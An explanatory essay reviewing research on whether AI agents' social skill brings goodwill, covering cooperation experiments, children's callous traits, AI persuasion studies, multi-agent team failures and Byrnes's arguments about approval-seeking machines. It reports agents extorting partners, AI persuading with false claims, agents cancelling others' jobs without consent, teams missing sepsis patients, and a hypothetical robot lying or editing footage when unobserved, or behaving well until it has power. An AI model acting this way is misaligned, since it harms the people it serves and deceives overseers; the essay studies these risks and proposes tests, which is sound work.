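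The team measured learning from the expert on a scale where 0 means the agent gains nothing from the expert, about 0.75 means it follows but doesn't remember, and 1 means it follows and remembers perfectly. With all the ingredients, the agent reached 0.85 in new, empty worlds with four spheres, where the expert was a replay of a person's movements. On the same scale, the learners in Craftax scored about −0.06, or −0.01 with the prediction task, and neither score differs reliably from zero.

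This explains much of the contrast between the two studies. The expert in the landscape had valuable information that the learner couldn't see. In Craftax, a learner could find trees, stone and water alone and eventually do almost as well as the experts, so it had little to gain from watching them. When the DeepMind team kept the landscape small and flat, the agent first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route, and finally to find the right order by trial and error. It then no longer needed the expert, and its score for learning from others fell back towards zero.

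The prediction task serves a similar purpose to a newborn's preference for faces, since it makes the learner keep track of others before it has found out that they are useful. The team borrows Heyes's terms, calling this kind of learning a "cognitive gadget" and its ingredients a "starter kit". But the prediction task evidently wasn't enough in Craftax. A household robot would also need to be in the same room as a person when that person knew something it didn't, and to have a reward that depended on that knowledge.

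### Cooperation through varied partners

Recent work has produced cooperation without any reward for helping, fairness or influence. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player version of the coin game. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the agents were rewarded only for their own points.

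Weis and colleagues had agents play half their games against other learners and half against simple partners with fixed habits, such as cooperating 70% of the time after both players had cooperated. The habits were random, and nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had. The agents learned to cooperate with one another. When the researchers removed the fixed partners, or told agents in advance whom they were playing, the agents ended up defecting.

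Weis and colleagues first trained agents with fixed partners that all behaved differently, so an agent had to work out during each game how its partner reacted, and adjust. They then froze one of these adaptable agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, which means making cooperation worthwhile for the partner while taking the larger share.

For example, an extorter might cooperate 75% of the time after its partner cooperates and always defect after its partner defects. The partner does best by always cooperating, which earns it 0.5 points a round on average, while the extorter earns 1.25. When the researchers put two extorters together, each earned more by cooperating, so learning pushed both towards cooperation. An agent that knows from the start whom it is facing doesn't need to adapt during the game, so its partner can't exploit that adaptation.

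With one of the two learning methods, some pairs of extorters learned to cooperate but later went back to defecting. Agents trained with the mixed partners from the start settled on cooperation with both methods.

The designers did not write a social motive into these agents, but they set many of the conditions for learning. They chose a game in which the same two players meet 100 times and can respond to each other's moves. They gave the agents a memory of the whole game, picked the mixture of partners and hid the partners' identities. For one learning method, they also trained the agents beforehand on 200,000 games between players with random fixed habits.

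The agents cooperated because their partners could respond. When the agents worked out that a partner had fixed habits that didn't reward cooperation, they mostly defected. A toddler who hands over toys no matter what the robot does would be such a partner, so a robot trained this way might learn to take from the toddler but share with an older sister who shares back.

### Cooperation through varied kitchens

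Agents can also learn to work with new partners by training with one partner in many places. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, first tested this with two agents that each had to reach a different green square. A pair that always trains on the same layout may settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down". If red is then paired with a blue agent that learned the opposite rule, both head for the same square. Agents that trained with randomly placed squares couldn't rely on such a rule. With new partners, on a layout they hadn't seen, they scored 0.931 out of a possible 0.955.

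Jha and colleagues then used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and deliver onion soup. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to prepare agents for new partners by training them with many partners in one kitchen. Jha and colleagues trained each agent only with a copy of itself, but in kitchens drawn from up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ possible layouts. In 100 new kitchens, agents trained in one kitchen scored zero, including those trained with many partners. The agents trained in varied kitchens did much better, even with new partners. Extra training in one kitchen improved their results there but worsened them in the others.

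An agent trained in varied kitchens probably learns what the job requires, such as keeping out of the other cook's way, whereas an agent trained in one kitchen can memorise a sequence of moves. However, the designers gave both cooks the same reward for every soup, so neither could gain at the other's expense. They also made sure that two cooks could complete the task in every kitchen. The experiment therefore tests the skill of working together and doesn't address whether an agent would want to.

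### Do these agents cooperate with people?

Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people online to play with the agents in two difficult kitchens, 40 in each. The agents trained in varied kitchens had never seen either one, but they scored significantly higher with people than did agents that had trained in those two kitchens with many partners. They scored lower than agents trained with E3T, the best specialist method. The E3T agents had also trained in the test kitchens, with a partner that sometimes acted at random.

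People's ratings of the agents didn't match the scores. They found the agents trained in the varied kitchens the most adaptable, the most enjoyable and the least frustrating to play with, and these agents also bumped into people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that getting out of people's way and adapting to players with poor strategies may have lowered the agents' scores. A family might well prefer such a robot to one that made more soup but kept getting in the way.

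This is good evidence that a skill learned entirely among machines can carry over to people. It comes from short browser games in which the agent and the person had the same goal. The agent in DeepMind's landscape learned routes from recordings of people, and its interests didn't conflict with theirs either.

The evidence for social dilemmas is much more limited. Leibo, Hughes, Jaques, Weis and their colleagues tested their agents only with other agents, so their results don't show whether the agents would cooperate with people. Agents that learn to cooperate after 100 rounds with a quick, consistent partner may never learn to do so with a person, who responds more slowly and may be generous one day and too tired to cooperate the next.

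People could also teach a well-designed robot to stop cooperating. The agents with α and β at 0.8 would cooperate only if the others gave more than 87.5% of the time. In the final rounds of the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, nearly three-quarters of the players gave nothing. A robot with these settings would learn to keep its coins among such players, though relatives who expect to see one another again may be more generous. To keep cooperating, the robot would need partners who gave more, or a penalty for keeping coins.

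## Whether social skill brings goodwill with it

Weis and colleagues trained agents that worked out how each partner behaved. The agents then cooperated with partners who could respond and mostly took from those who couldn't, relying on the same skill for both. A household robot that reads people well could tell when a toddler is about to cry, but also when she won't notice that a toy is missing.

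If goodwill, meaning wanting others to do well, comes with social skill, every success in social training makes a robot safer to live with. Otherwise, training makes the robot better at getting whatever it is rewarded for. For example, the laundry robot with a negative sympathy weight would startle the woman more often as it got better at predicting her reactions.

### Callous-unemotional traits in children

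Some children show little empathy, little guilt and shallow emotions, which psychologists call callous-unemotional traits. Adults with psychopathy have them too. Viding and colleagues studied these traits in *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005). Teachers rated 3,687 pairs of British twins at the end of their first school year. The researchers selected 459 same-sex pairs in which at least one twin scored far above average for callousness, and looked at how callous the other twin was.

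The heritability of this high callousness was 67%, according to *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*. Viding and colleagues also looked at children who behaved very badly. Among the callous ones, genes had an extremely strong influence on bad behaviour and the twins' shared home had none. Among the others, both had a moderate influence.

Newer findings are broadly similar. In *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026) estimated heritability at 51% in 598 pairs of American twins from poorer neighbourhoods. In 6,743 British pairs, it was 59% or 67%, depending on whether the model allowed for a small effect of the shared home. The American sample is the more independent check, because the British twins came from the same long-running project as those in the 2005 study.

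Callousness may also develop in more than one way. In both samples, experiences that twins didn't share mattered more among anxious children. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that some of these children become callous in response to adversity, but they didn't measure trauma, and mothers supplied all the ratings.

A high score at seven also does not settle how a child will turn out. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, followed 8,958 pairs from the same British project to the age of 16. Genes explained 76.5% of the differences in children's starting levels but 43.6% of the differences in how they changed. The correlation between scores at seven and at 16 was only 0.31. *Role of Callous and Unemotional (CU) Traits on the Development of Youth* reports that researchers had not identified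 any specific genes for psychopathy.

These studies show that a child can have little concern for others even when a twin raised in the same home has much more. They provide less evidence that such a child understands other people well. The British questionnaire asked whether a child was considerate, felt guilty after doing wrong and had at least one good friend. Having a friend takes skill as well as concern, and none of the questions tested how well the child understood other people.

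Social skill and concern for others may support each other. Tomlinson and colleagues note that callous children with behaviour problems benefit from standard treatments, including training in recognising emotions, although their behaviour usually stays outside the normal range. Teaching a child to notice distress may therefore help if the child already has some concern for others.

### Does warm parenting change their course?

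Studies of ordinary families can't easily answer this, because parents both raise their children and pass on genes to them. Dotterer, Burt and colleagues (2021) studied 550 adolescent twins in *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits*. Callous or manipulative parents tended to be harsher and less warm, and their children tended to be more callous. Parenting, genes or both could explain the link.

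Adoption studies help separate inherited influences from the effects of parenting. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* describes research on 561 adopted children, in which those with fearless biological mothers were more likely to be fearless at 18 months and callous at 27 months. This pattern was weaker when the adoptive mother's parenting was very positive. *Parental positive regard and expressed emotion* reports a similar result for children whose biological mothers had behaved antisocially. Positive reinforcement, such as praise, from the adoptive mother at 18 months predicted less callousness later and offset some of the inherited risk. However, parenting was not randomly assigned, and affectionate toddlers may simply attract more praise.

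*Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits* describes a trial of parent training with 66 families, in which some parents were trained at home and others received ordinary services. In the trained group, children's psychopathy scores fell by 0.95 standard deviations, a large change, and most of the improvement remained after 20 months. Scores fell more for children whose mothers became less harsh and more consistent. This drop is measured from the children's own earlier scores, so it may include some improvement that would have happened without the training.

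*Treatment Outcomes of Children with Primary Versus Secondary Callous-Unemotional Traits* describes a newer treatment that coaches parents to be warm and emotionally responsive. Tomlinson and colleagues report that callous children who were also anxious improved faster during this treatment but lost their gains sooner afterwards.

Upbringing can therefore strengthen or weaken goodwill even when genes strongly influence it. *Warmth and reciprocity with mothers, and young children's resilience* gives a common explanation that warmth helps children form attachments and learn to respond to distress. Most callous children presumably still benefit from affection, but a robot might not.

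### AI that persuades better than debating champions

Persuasion is a social skill that can serve almost any motive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

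The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The figures below show how much each group changed people's agreement compared with the control chat.

| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
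| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

In a fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. People also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

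The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much information it provided. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which factual detail also mattered more than tailoring messages to the individual, though studies of tailoring conflict. These results are therefore better evidence that AI can influence people than that it can tell what they think or feel.

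The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied.

In these experiments, the researchers chose what the AI argued for, and instructions were enough to direct its skill. Save the Children benefited, but a robot rewarded for renewals of its own service contract could use the same skill on a lonely widower while seeming empathetic. Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on political views had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and about four and a half months after the donation experiment, its effect on new donations was no longer detectable. A household robot's influence might not fade in the same way, because it could repeat its case every morning.

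### The same model alone and in a team

Good conduct can also disappear when a model's surroundings change. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job either to one AI agent or to a team of nine copies of the same model, one managing and eight writing code. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

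The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 or less. In a test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with perfect choices, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between lives and money. Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single copy, a difference of about 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 for the remaining two. A model's gap on this task did not reliably predict its gap on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

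Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which also affects people who witness an emergency in a crowd. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they more often explained the problem away or left it to somebody else. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after accounting for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

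The best remedy was to put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. In the sepsis task, this raised the score by 32 points over an ordinary team. A similar arrangement also worked best for the older model with the clearest gap when the task was writing business proposals, some of them ethically dubious. Having coders review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety.

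The copies had identical training, so neither skill nor training explains why the teams missed more patients than a single agent did. The single agent's tendency to protect patients depended on its doing the whole job. All five models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and other companies' models might behave differently.

### One agent for each person

The agents in those teams shared a goal. In a household where each person has an agent, the agents may have different goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving everyone with teams in which each agent served one person and could message the others. The comparison covered 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, and the teams did worse in all four settings.

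In one setting, between four and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result and the team achieved 30%. As teams grew, fewer agents did anything. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs in which agents did this usually scored higher, so someone who looked only at the group's total would have preferred the agents that ignored other people's wishes.

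Another setting was a fully booked clinic, where an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving a routine appointment. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. In 57% of the teams' failures, the agent handling the patient had all the facts by its last action but still didn't get the patient seen in time. Many agents booked a later day to avoid moving anyone's appointment.

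When the agents arranged group meals and trips, one person in each group made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured these requests about twice as often as the teams did. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, another Claude model flagged an agent for making an unsupported claim about someone, but nobody checked that model's judgements against people's.

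Different remedies worked in different settings:

- For the computing budget, a team leader told to put the most valuable jobs first beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight.
- In the clinic, firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3% across all scenarios.
- For meals and trips, the researchers reran cases that teams had failed. Simply trying again honoured the request in 45.5% of Opus 5's cases, but blocking the final order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1%.

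None of these remedies changed the models' goals. Agents can seem more selfish or more considerate than they are, depending on whether messages get read and whether there is a good rule to follow. A robot's behaviour in one household may therefore reveal more about how the household is organised than about the robot's goodwill.

### Does kindness need a chance of being caught?

Byrnes hopes that a machine rewarded by people's approval would come to take pride in being decent. He is unsure whether that pride would last in a machine far more powerful than its teachers, and argues both sides.

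When he is tempted to lie, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed, because being caught is at least possible. A very powerful machine could find lies that nobody would ever discover, and then nothing would stop it from telling them. It could also get admiration more directly, by manipulating people into adoring it. On this view, approval keeps people cooperative only while they have roughly equal power and can shame one another.

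Suppose a robot has broken a vase. It would get 2 points of disapproval for admitting it, and 50 for being caught blaming the cat. Telling the truth therefore brings less disapproval on average if the chance of being caught is above 2/50, or 4%. If the robot can edit the security footage, that chance may fall to 0.1%, and lying would then bring less disapproval.

Byrnes replies that fear of being caught doesn't explain his honesty very well. He worries about being caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, yet when he is sure he is right, he will publicly contradict someone who is bound to think less of him for it. He is protecting his picture of himself as honest and correct. People also care how a cartoon character or Jesus would judge them, though nobody can manipulate a cartoon character into liking them. If the robot lost 3 points of pride for lying, whether or not anybody found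 out, it would tell the truth about the vase even with no chance of being caught.

The weak point is what keeps the pride in place. Suppose the robot occasionally has 4 points to gain from a lie, so it lies, and each undetected lie reduces the cost to its pride by a tenth. After four such lies, the cost is

3 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 1.97

This is less than the 2 points it would gain by blaming the cat, so it now lies about vases too. Byrnes notes that people seem to need outside correction, since some go badly wrong when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. His counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee still had to deal with colleagues, voters and foreign governments.

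Designers could stop the robot's pride from changing after training. The penalty for lying would then stay at 3, but the robot also couldn't learn to feel bad about a kind of deception that its training hadn't covered, such as editing footage. Byrnes finds it hard to accept either stopping the change or allowing it.

A persuasive machine could also keep its pride in following people's norms while changing the norms themselves. If it also wanted people to feel as much pleasure as possible, it might gradually talk them into norms that allowed it to drug them. Byrnes replies that a machine with foresight would notice where this was heading and would object if it was proud of respecting people. That depends on the pride being strong enough, and he doesn't know how strong to make it. He concludes that some motives can survive a huge difference in power, but only if designers set them up correctly.

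### Why not rely on good behaviour?

One could object that people never see one another's motives either. Parents choose a babysitter from references, a conversation and a few trial evenings. If a robot cooperates in thousands of varied situations, people who still demand proof of its goodwill are holding it to a standard that no babysitter meets. Engineers can also test a robot far more thoroughly than parents can test a babysitter, by restoring it to the same state and changing one detail at a time.

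For many jobs, this is a good argument. A robot that always passes the food serves the brother well whatever its reasons, and the sepsis teams show that a disposition to protect patients isn't enough if nobody acts on it. But a robot with a perfect test record can still fail often in use. A robot that fails in 1% of situations has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it then makes 50 such decisions a day, it will fail about once every two days.

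Parents also have some reason to expect a babysitter to be kind in situations her references don't cover, because she has a human brain and probably wants company, feels guilt and dislikes hearing a child cry. They have less reason to expect this of a robot unless somebody has examined its reward function or what it has learned. Unlike the babysitter, a robot might also suddenly gain control of the locks, the bank account and the security footage, and even among people, a good record is an unreliable guide to how someone will use unchecked power.

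### Tests that separate skill from motive

A useful test changes something that matters to a robot seeking approval or to one that wants people to do well, but not to both. The household test by Kim and colleagues made no such change.

| What changes | A robot that mainly wants approval | A robot that wants people to do well |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will find out what it did | Helps less | Helps as much as before |
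| It gains power over the people who judge it | Uses the power to secure praise | Still acts for their benefit |
| A harmful answer would please someone | Gives the pleasing answer | Gives the useful answer |

For the first test, engineers could put copies of the robot in a room where a grandmother has fallen asleep and dropped her pills. Half the copies would have good reason to think that someone will review a recording, and the other half that no recording exists. If the robot's true rate of picking up the pills is about 90% in both conditions, then with 200 trials of each, chance will rarely produce a gap of more than six percentage points. A larger gap would suggest that being watched affects the robot's behavior. No gap would be reassuring only if the copies in the second group believed that no one would see what they did, and even then they might be acting out of habit.

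Tests that set a person's approval against their welfare need careful design, because a robot that overrides someone's wishes isn't showing goodwill either. Suppose a grandfather asks the robot to tell him the truth about his health readings, even if it upsets him. Later, he says he hopes a bad reading was a mistake. Agreeing might win his approval, but a robot that cares about him has a reason not to agree, because he asked for the truth. Researchers could also adapt the donation experiment by asking a model to raise money when false claims would bring in more and donors couldn't check them, then counting the false claims.

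The effect of power on a robot's conduct is the hardest thing to test. Paliskara and colleagues ran a mild version of such a test when they let agents cancel other people's jobs, and the models behaved very differently. Engineers could go further by letting a robot first assign the chores, then control the shopping budget, then decide which complaints reach its makers, and watching for when its conduct changes. But they can't safely give it the amount of power Byrnes worries about, and a simulation works only if the robot believes it is real. Byrnes points out that a ruthless machine afraid of being caught would wait until it had a good enough plan. Such a machine could pass every step its makers were willing to try.
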